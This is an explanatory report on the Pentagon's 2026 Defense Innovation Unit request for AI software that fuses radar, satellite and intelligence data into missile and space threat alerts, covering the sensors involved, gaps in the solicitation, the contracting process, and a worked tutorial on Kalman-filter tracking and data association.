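# The Pentagon's 2026 search for AI to identify space and missile threats

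## What do missile warning and space tracking involve?

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys prototypes of commercial technology for military use, asked companies for AI software that would combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and issue alerts about space and missile threats within seconds. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, lists the features DIU wants in the software (the Synthesis Engine) and does not describe a working system.

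The software would help with two jobs that the US military already does with older tools. Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, estimating where the missile is going and alerting those who must act. Space tracking, which the military calls space domain awareness, means finding and following objects in orbit and judging what they are doing. Peck (2026) wrote in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that missile defence operators have to cope with fast objects, short timelines and sometimes unclear sensor data.

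### From launch to impact

A ballistic missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, about the distance from Siberia to the American Midwest, flies for about half an hour. Its engines burn for only the first three to five minutes, and it coasts for most of the flight.

Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust against the cooler Earth, usually within the first minute or so of flight, once the missile has climbed above any cloud. Software combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity that includes the uncertainty. It can also compare the brightness of the exhaust and the length of the burn with a threat model, a stored description of how a weapon looks and performs. A good match suggests the type of missile and therefore its range.

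When the engines stop, the missile is moving at roughly 7 kilometres a second and its bright exhaust disappears. Gravity then controls nearly all of its motion, so its position and velocity at burnout determine the rest of its path, including where it lands. According to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, traditional missiles can be detected and tracked because they have powerful boosters and follow predictable paths.

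Predicting the point of impact precisely is harder. If a missile takes the lowest-energy path to a target 10,000 kilometres away, an error of one metre per second in its estimated speed moves the predicted impact by about 6 kilometres. An early estimate from a satellite may show which continent the missile is heading for but be much too rough to show which city.

As radar measurements come in, the predicted impact area shrinks. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it measures distance directly and works just as well on a cold target. The curve of the Earth limits its reach, though. A missile of this range peaks at around 1,300 kilometres, where it is above the horizon for radars up to about 3,800 kilometres away along the ground.

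By then the missile may have become several objects. The warhead separates from the last rocket stage, and debris or decoys may travel alongside it. In a vacuum, a light decoy and a heavy warhead fall along the same path, so the radar has to track "closely spaced objects", which are so near each other that a sensor may register them as one or confuse them. The air starts to slow the lighter pieces at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and impact follows within a minute or so.

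All of this happens faster at shorter ranges. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at 45 degrees over a distance R stays up for about √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). That gives roughly four minutes for a range of 300 kilometres and seven and a half for 1,000 kilometres, with the engines burning for the first minute or so. If a warning crew needs three minutes to agree on what it is looking at, that takes up a tenth of an intercontinental missile's flight but most of a 300-kilometre missile's flight.

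Hypersonic gliders make it harder to predict where the weapon will land, as well as disrupting the timing. A rocket launches the glider with the usual hot exhaust, but the glider then drops back into the upper atmosphere and flies the rest of the way on lift, at more than five times the speed of sound, and it can turn as it flies. At ten times the speed of sound, a ten-degree turn ten minutes before impact changes where it lands by about 350 kilometres.

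The glider is also harder to detect. After burnout, satellites can detect only the heat of its skin, which is much fainter than a rocket exhaust. GAO reports that current US warning satellites do not easily detect, identify or track such weapons. Ground radars pick the glider up late because it flies low. At a height of 50 kilometres, it comes over the horizon only about 800 kilometres from the radar, a distance it covers in around four minutes at ten times the speed of sound.

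### Following objects in orbit

A satellite in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and a radar on the ground typically has it in view for ten minutes or less at a time. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, circle at the same rate as the Earth rotates, so they stay over the same region. Few radars can detect objects that far away. Telescopes can detect the sunlight these satellites reflect, but they need darkness and a clear sky, and a single telescope measures a satellite's direction but not its distance. There are tens of thousands of objects to track and far fewer sensors, so the sensors observe each object only occasionally.

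Software fills the gaps between observations by fitting an orbit to the measurements from one pass, calculating where the object should be at the next, and correcting the orbit when new measurements arrive. This works well for debris and dead satellites, although in low orbit, drag from the thin upper atmosphere varies with solar activity, which gradually makes the forecast less accurate.

A satellite with fuel can make its predicted position wrong much faster. Suppose it fires a thruster and speeds up by one metre per second, a slow walking pace. Its orbit rises slightly and each lap takes a little longer, so it falls behind its predicted position by about three metres every second, or about 260 kilometres after a day. A telescope pointed at the expected position may find nothing there, while another sensor records an object that matches no known orbit. Someone then has to work out that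 the missing satellite and the unexplained object are the same. If several satellites were flying close together when one of them moved, it is easy to misidentify the one that moved.

Analysts also can tell little about an object's purpose from its position alone. Defense Daily's *DoD Wants Space-Based Commercial Imagery Solutions For Domain Awareness In GEO* covers a separate request, in which DIU looked for companies that could photograph satellites in geosynchronous orbit from other satellites. DIU wanted images sharp enough to identify an object and assess battle damage, to fill a gap in the Pentagon's knowledge of that region.

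### The American sensors in late 2026

The United States has just retired its oldest missile warning satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program took part in a manoeuvring exercise in early September 2026 and then moved to a graveyard orbit. The programme, which dated from 1970, was first meant to deter a Soviet first strike by ensuring that Washington would detect one. In 1991 it detected the launch of shorter-range missiles in Iraq.

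| Satellites | Orbit | Number | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 launched, the last in 2007 | Retired in September (Albon) |
| Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, counting sensors carried on other satellites (GAO) | In service |
| Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geosynchronous and polar | 4 planned | First satellite complete in January |
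| Medium Earth orbit warning satellites | Medium | 24 to 36 planned | First launch due in 2026 |
| Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture | Low | 616 planned in the first three operational batches, relay satellites included | Launches under way |

SBIRS now provides most of the satellite missile warning. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, lists six main satellites in geosynchronous orbit and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits. The sensors spend much of each orbit over the far north, where geosynchronous satellites have a poor view. The replacements are late. GAO's July *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the launch of the first next-generation geosynchronous satellite at October 2026 at the earliest, seven months later than the previous year's estimate, because of a crowded launch schedule. The builder of its sensor payload reported a cost overrun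 of about $340 million and blamed engineering problems and complex software. The two polar satellites should follow in 2028 and 2030.

The bigger change is the move to lower orbits. A few expensive satellites that appear to stay still in the sky make good targets, and GAO notes that, according to the Pentagon, China and Russia are both building anti-satellite weapons. A network of hundreds of cheaper satellites would still work after losing a few. These satellites might also track hypersonic weapons better because they are closer. But a low satellite can see any one part of the Earth for only about ten minutes, and its speed makes it harder to distinguish a missile from the moving background. The Space Development Agency, which is in charge of the low-orbit network for the Pentagon, has to replace each satellite after about five years. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the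 network through fiscal year 2029.

The low-orbit network has shown modest results so far. An agency official told GAO that the demonstration satellites tracked a short-range ballistic missile through its flight and sent raw data to the ground. The agency had planned a fuller test, in which the satellites would find advanced threats such as hypersonic weapons without prompting and pass the tracks through the relay network, but it cut this back to a series of separate demonstrations. It has still kept launching satellites. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force successfully launches additional Tranche 1 satellites* reports that one mission carried 21 relay satellites. According to planning documents, the network will reach full capability with the third operational batch, whose launches start in 2029. GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026) describes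 the effort as already behind schedule and above its first cost estimates.

Large ground-based early-warning radars in California, Massachusetts, Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the main approaches to North America and also track satellites. The newest addition is the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska. "Discrimination" means telling a warhead from the objects around it. The U.S. Space Force says its Combat Forces Command accepted the radar for operations in December 2025. Other ground-based sensors only track objects in orbit. The Space Fence, a radar in the Marshall Islands, follows small objects at low altitude, and a set of telescopes covers the higher orbits.

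A Space Force unit called Mission Delta 4 runs missile warning from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Defense Daily has reported that warnings from SBIRS go to the president, the defence secretary, the intelligence agencies and the combatant commanders. Combatant commanders are the senior officers who direct US forces in a region or a field such as space. The warnings travel through command and control (C2), meaning the people, software and links that commanders use to receive information and give orders.

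### Many systems, many formats

Each family of sensors was developed under its own programme, usually with its own contractors and ground software. The low-orbit network has the same problem internally, because four companies hold the tracking contracts for its first two operational batches and each supplies and operates its own ground system. According to GAO, a processor on each satellite picks possible missiles out of the raw images and forms two-dimensional tracks, which record the object's position, its motion across the field of view and its brightness. The satellite sends these tracks to its contractor's ground system. A common system at each of two operations centres then gathers the tracks, sends them on to military and intelligence users, and combines them into three-dimensional tracks.

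That last step is sensor fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate. One satellite's image gives a missile's direction but not its distance. Two satellites looking from different angles can locate the missile where their lines of sight cross. These reports all come from the same kind of sensor, in a format that one agency chose. But adding a radar track from Alaska, a SBIRS detection and an intelligence report that a missile unit left its garrison the night before means combining data from programmes that never had to share a format.

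Secrecy also divides the data, because the Pentagon runs separate networks for different levels of classification. A report that would reveal how an agency obtained it may be on a network that the crew watching the radar cannot access. Moving the report to a lower level requires a review, which takes time. DIU wants the Synthesis Engine to combine data including classified intelligence reports, video and radar feeds, so a supplier would have to deal with this barrier as well as the technical ones.

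Auditors have worried about these connections for years. In 2021 GAO found that the agencies planning future infrared warning satellites had not formalised how they would work together. In another review, covered by Defense Daily, GAO warned that the ground system for the next-generation satellites might not be ready when the first one arrived. That system, FORGE, has since reached a milestone, which Space Systems Command celebrated with claims of better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Those claims come from the buyer, and the record of similar projects calls for some caution. Raytheon asked to end its contract for seven low-orbit tracking satellites after underestimating how much software they needed, including software for when a satellite loses its link to the ground. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for the GPS satellites after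 tests with the rest of the GPS network revealed extensive problems. GAO put the cost of that system's software at about $3.2 billion.

These audits cover cost, schedule and technical readiness. They help explain why the data arrive in pieces, but they do not measure how long operators spend putting the pieces together. Their closest evidence about operators comes from the combatant commands, which told GAO they had too little insight into what the low-orbit network would deliver and when. Officials at those commands also said nobody had asked them for feedback on the missile-tracking demonstrations.

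## What did the Pentagon ask for in September 2026?

DIU's solicitation, project number PROJ00716, begins with the same problem of scattered data. DIU adds that today's tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart and following "emerging threats", and that their threat models go out of date.

DIU does not define "emerging threats", though hypersonic gliders would fit. The complaint about threat models is clearer. If a country gives a missile a longer-burning motor, the stored description of that missile becomes wrong, and software that relies on it may mistake the missile for another type or underestimate its range.

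### Inputs and outputs

The Synthesis Engine would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data (maps and other information tied to places) and classified intelligence reports. Radar data may update many times a second, while an intelligence report is text that may be a day old. DIU's solicitation does not name specific radars, satellites or databases, so companies could not tell from it which formats their software would have to handle.

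The software should find patterns in these inputs and predict threats in ways "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". DIU gives no measure for this, and it appears in the general description, not in the list of requirements.

DIU also wants the software to continuously update "weapons-system performance models". After a launch, for instance, it might revise the stored burn time for that type of missile. This would help with the outdated models, but if the software misidentified the missile, it would write the measurements into the wrong model, and later identifications would rely on the error. DIU doesn't say whether a person would have to approve such changes.

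People would get visual displays, and other software would get the results through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed ways for programs to exchange data. DIU intends the APIs to "drive" automated C2 workflows, so another machine might act on a result before anyone looks at it.

Each alert would carry a confidence score, which estimates how likely the alert is to be right. The alerts have to suit three arrangements. With an analyst in the loop, a person must approve each result before anyone acts on it. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. The third arrangement is an automated workflow. DIU does not specify which decisions would use which arrangement.

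### Requirements and preferences

DIU divides the features into those that "compelling solutions must have" and "differentiators", which count in a bidder's favour. The main features in each group are listed below.

| Subject | Required | Counts in a bidder's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 5 seconds at most, 2 seconds desired | Proof of staying under 2 seconds during peak bursts |
| Data volume | 20 to 30 MB a minute, bursts up to about 5 GB a minute | Proof of stable operation at the peak rate |
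| Detection, classification and attribution | Faster than now | Track record or benchmarks showing large gains in speed and accuracy |
| Closely spaced objects | High-confidence notifications, even with degraded data | No further item |
| Evaluation | Documents on algorithms, models and data | Demonstrated ability to validate models on representative operational cases |
| Simulated threats | No item | Ability to generate or use synthetic data and simulations |
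| Upkeep | Components that can be upgraded separately | Automated deployment, monitoring and retraining; support around the clock |

Attribution here means assigning an event to a country, unit or weapon type. The Pentagon requires an improvement in "timelines", meaning speed, and mentions "accuracy" only among the differentiators. A company could therefore meet every numerical requirement with software that was fast but often wrong, although the evaluators would presumably notice the errors.

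Peck reported that contractors should demonstrate the gains in speed and accuracy, but under the solicitation a record of such gains only helps a bid. DIU also does not name the "existing baseline systems" for the comparison, so two bidders could each report a large improvement over different tools.

The two lists overlap on storage of several years' data and low-latency processing. The required list is also less strict than it looks, because DIU's general procedure for its competitions, *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), does not provide for automatic rejection of a bid that misses one item. Under that procedure, evaluators judge whether an idea is relevant, unusual and technically sound.

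The security demands are more conventional. DIU wants software packaged in containers, which are self-contained units that run the same way on different computers. The software must have no known flaws rated critical or high in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and must control access for several partners. DIU does not say whether "partners" means allied countries, other agencies or both.

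DIU also asks for open standards and non-proprietary output formats. Peck described this as an open-source system, but open standards and open-source software are different. The Department of Defense's *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)* defines open-source software as software whose human-readable source code is available for use, study and reuse. An open standard is a published rule for how programs exchange or store data. A company can follow one and still keep its code secret, just as many commercial programs with secret code can save PDF files. The two ideas are also separate in a later Department of Defense memo, under which a system with a modular design can use open-source software while its critical parts stay protected in separate modules.

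Open formats would let the Pentagon replace one company's display or database without rebuilding everything else, but they would not give it the right to read or change the code used to identify missiles. The government would have to negotiate that right with the supplier.

### Five seconds, and how much data?

In the solicitation, latency is the time from when data reach the software to when a person or program can see or query the result. DIU sets a "threshold" of 5 seconds, the slowest it would accept, and an "objective" of 2 seconds. Five seconds is short even in a four-minute missile flight, but it excludes the time a sensor takes to detect something, process it and send it on.

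The normal data rate is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes a minute, or about 83 megabytes a second. The burst rate is roughly 170 to 250 times the normal rate.

Some press accounts left the time unit out of the burst figure. Peck gave it as five gigabytes, and Libertad Digital's *El Pentágono recurre a la IA para identificar amenazas espaciales y de misiles* (2026), which drew on that article, repeated it. Jamison's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) correctly gave it as a rate per minute. Without the time unit, an engineer cannot tell from the figure how fast the software has to be. Five gigabytes spread over an hour, for example, would be only 1.4 megabytes a second, which an ordinary laptop could easily receive.

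Delays build up during a burst if the software is even slightly too slow. Suppose it can process 75 megabytes a second, 10% less than the peak rate. Every second of the burst then adds about 8 megabytes to a queue. After 45 seconds the queue holds 375 megabytes, which takes 5 seconds to clear, so new data wait 5 seconds before processing starts and would exceed the 5-second limit. This would probably occur when many things were happening at once. DIU does not state how long a burst might last or make clear whether the limit applies during one, since it explicitly links latency to peak load only in the differentiators.

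The normal rate works out at 2.7 to 4 megabits a second, about as much as one compressed high-definition video stream. That is surprisingly low for what DIU calls "massive streams" of data. Raw images would exceed that rate. For example, an infrared camera with a million pixels that records two bytes per pixel, ten times a second, produces 20 megabytes every second, so it would use up a minute's allowance in a second or so.

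Finished tracks take up far less space. A track needs three numbers for position, three for velocity and 21 to describe the uncertainty in those six and how their errors are related. At eight bytes per number, plus a time and a label, each track takes up about 250 bytes. At 25 megabytes a minute, the software could receive about 100,000 track reports every minute.

The most likely explanation is that other systems would do much of the processing before the data reached the Synthesis Engine. DIU does not describe the incoming data, so this is an inference, but it fits the low-orbit warning satellites, which pick out possible missiles on board and send tracks to the ground. The normal rate might instead describe a quiet day, with video and imagery arriving mainly in bursts, or it might apply only to a small prototype.

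If the inference is right, the Synthesis Engine would never receive the signal of a faint missile that a satellite's processor had discarded as noise. It would also have much less information for separating two objects that a radar's software had merged into one track. Both are among the problems that DIU wants solved, and more AI at the end of the processing chain might not solve them.

The low rate makes storage easy. The software would receive 29 to 43 gigabytes a day, or about 10 to 16 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives. An hour at the burst rate would add 300 gigabytes, about as much as the software would normally receive in 7 to 10 days.

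### Reasons, scores and records

DIU requires outputs with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". These help with different problems.

Transparent reasoning would let an operator see why the software raised an alert. An explanation might be that the brightness of an exhaust matched that of a certain missile and that a radar had confirmed its speed. The operator could then check whether the radar was tracking the same object. DIU does not define how detailed an explanation has to be, or require evidence that it reflects how the software reached its result. Such evidence matters because modern AI models can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how they reached their answer.

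The confidence score would help operators and machines decide which alerts to deal with first. DIU sets no standard for calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Software would still meet the requirement to provide a score even if only six in ten of the alerts it scored at 90% were real.

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. It helps prevent double counting. If two intelligence reports describe a missile unit leaving its base but both rely on the same intercepted message, software that treated them as independent would overestimate the likelihood that the unit had left. If engineers discover that a sensor's clock was wrong all morning, they can use provenance to find every alert that depended on it. Provenance also lets software identify which parts of an alert came from a secret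 source, which it must do before showing the alert to a partner without access to that source.

Companies must also document their algorithms, models, training data and test data for government evaluation, including how they generated the data. Evaluators could use this to check whether a company had tested its model on examples too similar to its training data. But DIU also favours bidders who can retrain and deploy models automatically, so the documents could become outdated, and a retrained model might behave differently from the one the evaluators examined. The solicitation does not specify how often companies would have to update the documents or how often the government would have to repeat the evaluation.

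### What the project description leaves out

DIU sets no limit on false alarms or missed threats, which is the biggest gap in its request. At 100,000 reports a minute, software that wrongly raised an alert for one report in a million would produce a false alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. A company could cut that number by requiring stronger evidence for each alert, but the software would then miss more real threats or report them later. Without limits on both kinds of error, each bidder has to choose its own balance between them.

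The gap also makes the speed requirement harder to interpret. DIU does not specify whether the first result has to be good enough to act on, so software could display a guess within two seconds and correct it half a minute later. Two products with the same latency may differ greatly in how long a crew must wait for an answer it can use.

DIU doesn't name a particular command as the user. It mentions "frontline operators" and describes the buyer only as the department as a whole. A crew that warns of missile attack would want different software from an analyst who studies satellites over several weeks. DIU asks for processing in both "high-speed/low-volume" and "low-speed/high-volume" threat scenarios, but doesn't explain the terms. They may mean a few fast missiles and many slower objects.

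DIU's *Hydra*, another 2026 solicitation, is more specific. It asked for software to link the Space Force's separate ground systems and named the Space Force and its 13 Mission Deltas as users. Companies had to install the software within six months, connect two Deltas within twelve, and connect at least three within eighteen. The Synthesis Engine has no such milestones.

Neither project description gives a budget, and DIU's past awards are only a rough guide. In slides for an August 2025 meeting, DIU (2025) counted 532 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion, an average of about $4.5 million each. Those awards covered everything from drones to energy projects, so the Synthesis Engine could cost far more or less than the average.

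Some of the vagueness is deliberate. DIU states in its procedure that it writes its requests more broadly than ordinary government solicitations, to leave companies room for ideas and attract those that have never sold to the government. That is a reasonable way to find a product the buyer has not thought of, but a less convincing reason not to mention errors, because DIU could have asked bidders for their false-alarm and miss rates without telling them how to build the product.

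DIU may have filled some gaps in private. Companies that reached the second stage were to receive a letter with "expanded details" for their pitches, and the eventual agreement must set conditions for success. The letter or the agreement might include limits on errors.

### How DIU buys software

DIU's procedure has three stages, and the government normally pays nothing towards a company's costs in any of them. A company first sends a short description of its idea, which DIU recommends keeping to no more than five pages or fifteen slides. Evaluators assess each description against the stated problem and do not rank it against the others.

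DIU then invites some of the companies to pitch, in person or online. At this point they must give a rough price and schedule and identify any restrictions on the government's use of their intellectual property. Those that succeed may be invited to write a full proposal and negotiate an agreement. The work should generally take no more than 24 months.

DIU's 2025 slides show about 20 to more than 110 companies at the first stage, 5 to 20 at the pitch and 1 to 5 receiving prototype agreements. Only one or two go on to wider use. DIU aims to award a contract in 60 to 90 days.

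The agreement is an "other transaction", which does not have to follow the usual federal purchasing rules. Congress authorised such agreements for prototypes in *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. § 4022). If DIU expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million, its director must justify the use of this authority in writing. Above $500 million, the defence committees in Congress must also receive 30 days' notice.

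The law also normally requires agreements worth more than $5 million to let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the participants' records. Companies are exempt if they have had no other agreement giving the government audit rights in the previous year. New suppliers, which DIU particularly wants to attract, are the most likely to qualify.

A successful prototype can lead directly to a much larger order. Under the United States Code, the Pentagon may give the same company a production contract without another competition if it chose the company competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully. Any part of the Pentagon could use the contract. If officials expect production to cost more than $100 million, they must justify it in writing and notify Congress.

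DIU considers a project successful if it met its key technical goals, satisfied the measures in the agreement, or produced "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. Officials can also move one useful part into production before the rest is finished. This makes sense for software, where a good display may be ready long before a good classifier. But the public documents for the competition that closed in September 2026 contain no minimum accuracy, and that competition could be the only one before the Synthesis Engine enters wide use.

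### Who could bid

DIU opened the competition to American and foreign companies, alone or in teams. The law adds conditions meant to bring in new suppliers. Bidders can qualify by giving a significant role to a "nontraditional" defence contractor. The term broadly means a company that has gone at least a year without a Pentagon contract under the full federal cost accounting rules. Bidders can also qualify if all the significant participants are small businesses. Otherwise, sources outside the federal government must pay at least a third of the cost.

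The solicitation's summary omits two options in the United States Code. A nonprofit research institution can also fill the significant role, and a senior official can approve a deal in exceptional circumstances. A large established contractor can therefore take part without paying a third of the cost if it finds a suitable partner.

Secrecy rules would exclude more companies than these conditions do. A winner must be able to obtain a facility clearance, which permits a company to handle classified information. It must also assign staff cleared for Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for intelligence that needs extra protection. These clearances must last through the prototype and any later production. DIU warns foreign-owned companies that their chance of winning an agreement may depend on getting such approvals, so the invitation to international bidders is probably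 more restrictive than it sounds.

Companies must keep their briefs, pitches and proposals unclassified, and DIU expects them to demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment. A company can therefore compete before it has every clearance, but its demonstration cannot include classified intelligence reports, one of the inputs that the software is supposed to combine. It would have to use public, simulated or otherwise releasable data. A good result would show that the software runs and can combine those data, but it would be weak evidence of how well the software handles real warning data. Evaluators would have to test that later.

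### No announced award by early December

Bidding closed on 24 September 2026. No public report of an award for the Synthesis Engine had appeared by 6 December. DIU treats submissions as confidential, so the bidders are not publicly known. Peck mentioned that Northrop Grumman was working with the AI company Camgian on missile defence, and BAE with Scale AI, as examples of a wider trend, but he did not report that any of them had bid.

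DIU may not have been late. If its goal of 60 to 90 days runs from the closing date, an award would have been due between 23 November and 23 December. An agreement might also exist without an announcement, as happened with Hydra. Bids for that project closed on 15 June. Minadeo (2026) reported in *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* on 4 December that DIU had chosen Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake. A Snowflake spokesperson told him that the company had received its agreement in September.

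If the Synthesis Engine followed the same timetable, DIU would sign an agreement between mid-December and early January, and the news would come out around mid-March 2027. This forecast is weak because it relies on one project. The public might also learn little from the announcement, since Minadeo found that DIU's Hydra announcement did not make clear the type, value or length of the awards.

The competition could also end without a winner. If DIU has not found the money to proceed within 180 days of a company's pitch, that company can no longer receive an award under the solicitation.

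## How can software combine reports from many sensors into one track?

DIU suggests several techniques, including machine learning, computer vision and knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them), but lets bidders choose how to track objects. A company could build the Synthesis Engine around methods that radar engineers developed decades ago, newer neural networks, or both, which seems most likely.

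When reports arrive, the software generally converts them to a common time and coordinate system and predicts where each tracked object should be at that time. It rules out implausible matches, assigns reports to tracks and updates the estimates. Finally, it starts tracks for new objects and drops tracks that have stopped receiving reports. Matching reports to tracks, which engineers call data association, accounts for most of the difficulty.

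### A common time and coordinate system

A radar measures an object's distance and two angles from its own position on the ground. An infrared camera on a satellite measures two angles from a moving platform. Software can compare their reports only after converting both to one coordinate system, usually one centred on the Earth and rotating with it. The conversion requires each sensor's position and exact pointing direction at the time of the measurement. If a satellite is 36,000 kilometres from the object, a pointing error of a hundredth of a degree shifts the object's calculated position by about 6 kilometres.

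Timing errors cause similar problems. A missile coasting at 7 kilometres a second travels 3.5 kilometres in half a second, so two perfect measurements of its position made half a second apart will differ by that much. The software therefore needs the time each measurement was made, which may be well before it arrived.

Reports also arrive in the wrong order, because some pass through more relays than others. The software can wait for the late ones, which delays the result, or it can recalculate when they arrive. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach in a simulated satellite network. When a late report arrives, the software corrects the track's history to get close to the estimate it would have reached if the reports had arrived in order.

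### Predicting where each object will be

*State Estimation* (Li, 2026) explains prediction using the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If we know nothing else about it, it could be anywhere. If it is an aeroplane, it must be somewhere in east Asia, and if it has been flying west, it is probably near Wuhan. Tracking software predicts an object's position in a similar way, using a model of how the object moves.

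The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting an object's position and correcting the prediction with a new report. In one dimension, such as the distance along a line from west to east, the prediction takes two equations:

x⁻ = x + vΔt

P⁻ = P + Q

x is the last estimate of the object's position, v is its velocity (assumed known), Δt is the time since that estimate, and x⁻ is the predicted position. P is the variance of the last estimate, meaning the square of its standard deviation. Q is the extra variance that builds up because the object may not move exactly as the model assumes, and P⁻ is the variance of the prediction.

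Real trackers work in three dimensions and also estimate velocity, so the single numbers become vectors and matrices, but the steps stay the same. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) derives the general version and shows that the filter needs only the previous estimate, its uncertainty and the new measurement. The filter therefore doesn't have to store or reprocess older reports, which helps when thousands of tracks need updating every minute.

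The track's accuracy depends heavily on Q. A warhead coasting through space moves almost entirely under gravity, so engineers can set Q very low. A hypersonic glider may turn at any moment. If Q is too low for it, the filter gives too little weight to reports that show the turn, and the track drifts away from the object. If Q is too high, the track jumps with every random measurement error. Engineers usually tune Q by trial and error, according to Chiani and colleagues. Tuning is harder for a weapon they have rarely observed.

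### Ruling out implausible matches

Before combining two reports, the software should check that they could come from the same object. Suppose a radar measurement places an object 100 kilometres east of a reference point, with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres. An infrared measurement taken at the same moment places an object 106 kilometres east, with a standard deviation of 4 kilometres.

The two reports differ by 6 kilometres. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 2² + 4² = 20, so its standard deviation is about 4.5 kilometres. The reports are 1.3 standard deviations apart. Two reports of one object would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time, so the match is quite plausible.

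This check is called gating. A gate might reject only differences so large that they would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, which in this example means differences above about 11.5 kilometres. Reports that pass the gate could still come from two objects. For example, two missiles 6 kilometres apart could easily produce the same pair of reports.

### Assigning reports to tracks

With several objects, more than one match may pass the gate. For example, two tracks might have predicted positions of 0 and 4 kilometres, with new reports at 3 and 8 kilometres. The simplest rule matches the closest pair first, so the report at 3 goes to the track at 4, which leaves the report at 8 for the track at 0. The squared errors are 1 and 64, a total of 65.

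The other arrangement matches the report at 3 to the track at 0 and the report at 8 to the track at 4. Its squared errors are 9 and 16, a total of 25. If all the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the arrangement with the smallest total is also the most probable. Finding that arrangement is called global nearest neighbour association. Ten tracks and ten reports can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, but standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all.

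In the better arrangement in this example, both reports lie east of the predictions, by 3 and 4 kilometres. If both objects are flying east at 7 kilometres a second, a clock error of half a second would explain nearly all of the offsets. Moving both predictions 3.5 kilometres east reduces the total squared error from 25 to 0.5. An assignment algorithm compares only the arrangements it receives, so separate software is needed to detect errors that affect every track in the same way.

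### Updating the estimates

Once a report has a track, the Kalman filter corrects the prediction:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x⁺ = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)

P⁺ = (1 − K)P⁻

The new symbols are z, the reported position, and R, the variance of that report. K, the Kalman gain, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the report. The results are x⁺, the updated position, and P⁺, its variance.

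To combine the radar and infrared reports with these equations, we can use the radar report as the starting estimate, so x⁻ is 100 and P⁻ is 4. For the infrared report, z is 106 and R is 16. K is then 4/20, or 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the infrared report, to 101.2 kilometres. The variance falls to 3.2, so the standard deviation is about 1.8 kilometres, slightly less than the radar's 2 kilometres.

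Weighting each report by the inverse of its variance gives the same answer. The radar's weight is 1/4 and the infrared sensor's is 1/16, so the radar counts four times as much. If a third sensor has independent errors, the software can repeat the update with that sensor's report.

Ten seconds later, an object moving east at 7 kilometres a second should be at 171.2 kilometres. If Q is 0.8 for that interval, the variance grows back to 4, which cancels the precision gained from the infrared sensor. The software therefore needs new reports to keep the track accurate.

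The gate has to come first because P⁺ depends on the variances but not on how well the reports agree. If the infrared report had been at 130 kilometres, the filter would have placed the object at 106 kilometres, 24 kilometres from that report, and still given a standard deviation of 1.8 kilometres.

Counting one report twice causes a similar error. If the radar report reaches the software by two routes and the software treats the copies as independent, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.4 kilometres even though the second copy adds no information. The provenance records that DIU requires could prevent this. In the network simulated by Draves and colleagues, each sensor's track has an identification number, and the computers that combine the data compare these numbers to find duplicates.

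### Starting and dropping tracks

A report that fits no existing track may come from a new object or be a false alarm. Software usually opens a provisional track and waits for more evidence. It often confirms the track after a set number of detections, such as three in five scans.

Suppose a sensor detects a real object on 90% of its scans, and a false report appears in the right place on 5% of them. After the first detection, a real object has a 99.6% chance of producing at least two more in the next four scans, while a false alarm has a 1.4% chance. Requiring at least two more detections therefore removes nearly all the false tracks and loses very few real ones.

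Confirming a track this way takes time, however. If the sensor scans every ten seconds, confirmation takes at least 20 seconds from the first detection. Faster software would not shorten this wait, but a second sensor could confirm the track between the first sensor's scans.

Dropping a track involves the same trade-off in reverse. If a sensor detects a real object 90% of the time, it will miss the object three times in a row only once in a thousand cases, so three misses might justify deleting the track. This rule would fail for a missile whose engines had just stopped, because an infrared sensor may lose the missile while it is still flying. The software would have to keep predicting the missile's path until a radar picked it up.

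### Keeping more than one answer open

If the software commits to the best assignment at every scan, an early mistake affects everything that follows. Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) postpones the choice. In the example with tracks at 0 and 4, the software would keep both possible assignments and calculate separate tracks for each. If the next few reports fitted one much better, it would drop the other. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) applies MHT to cameras on small spacecraft and describes it as a delayed decision.

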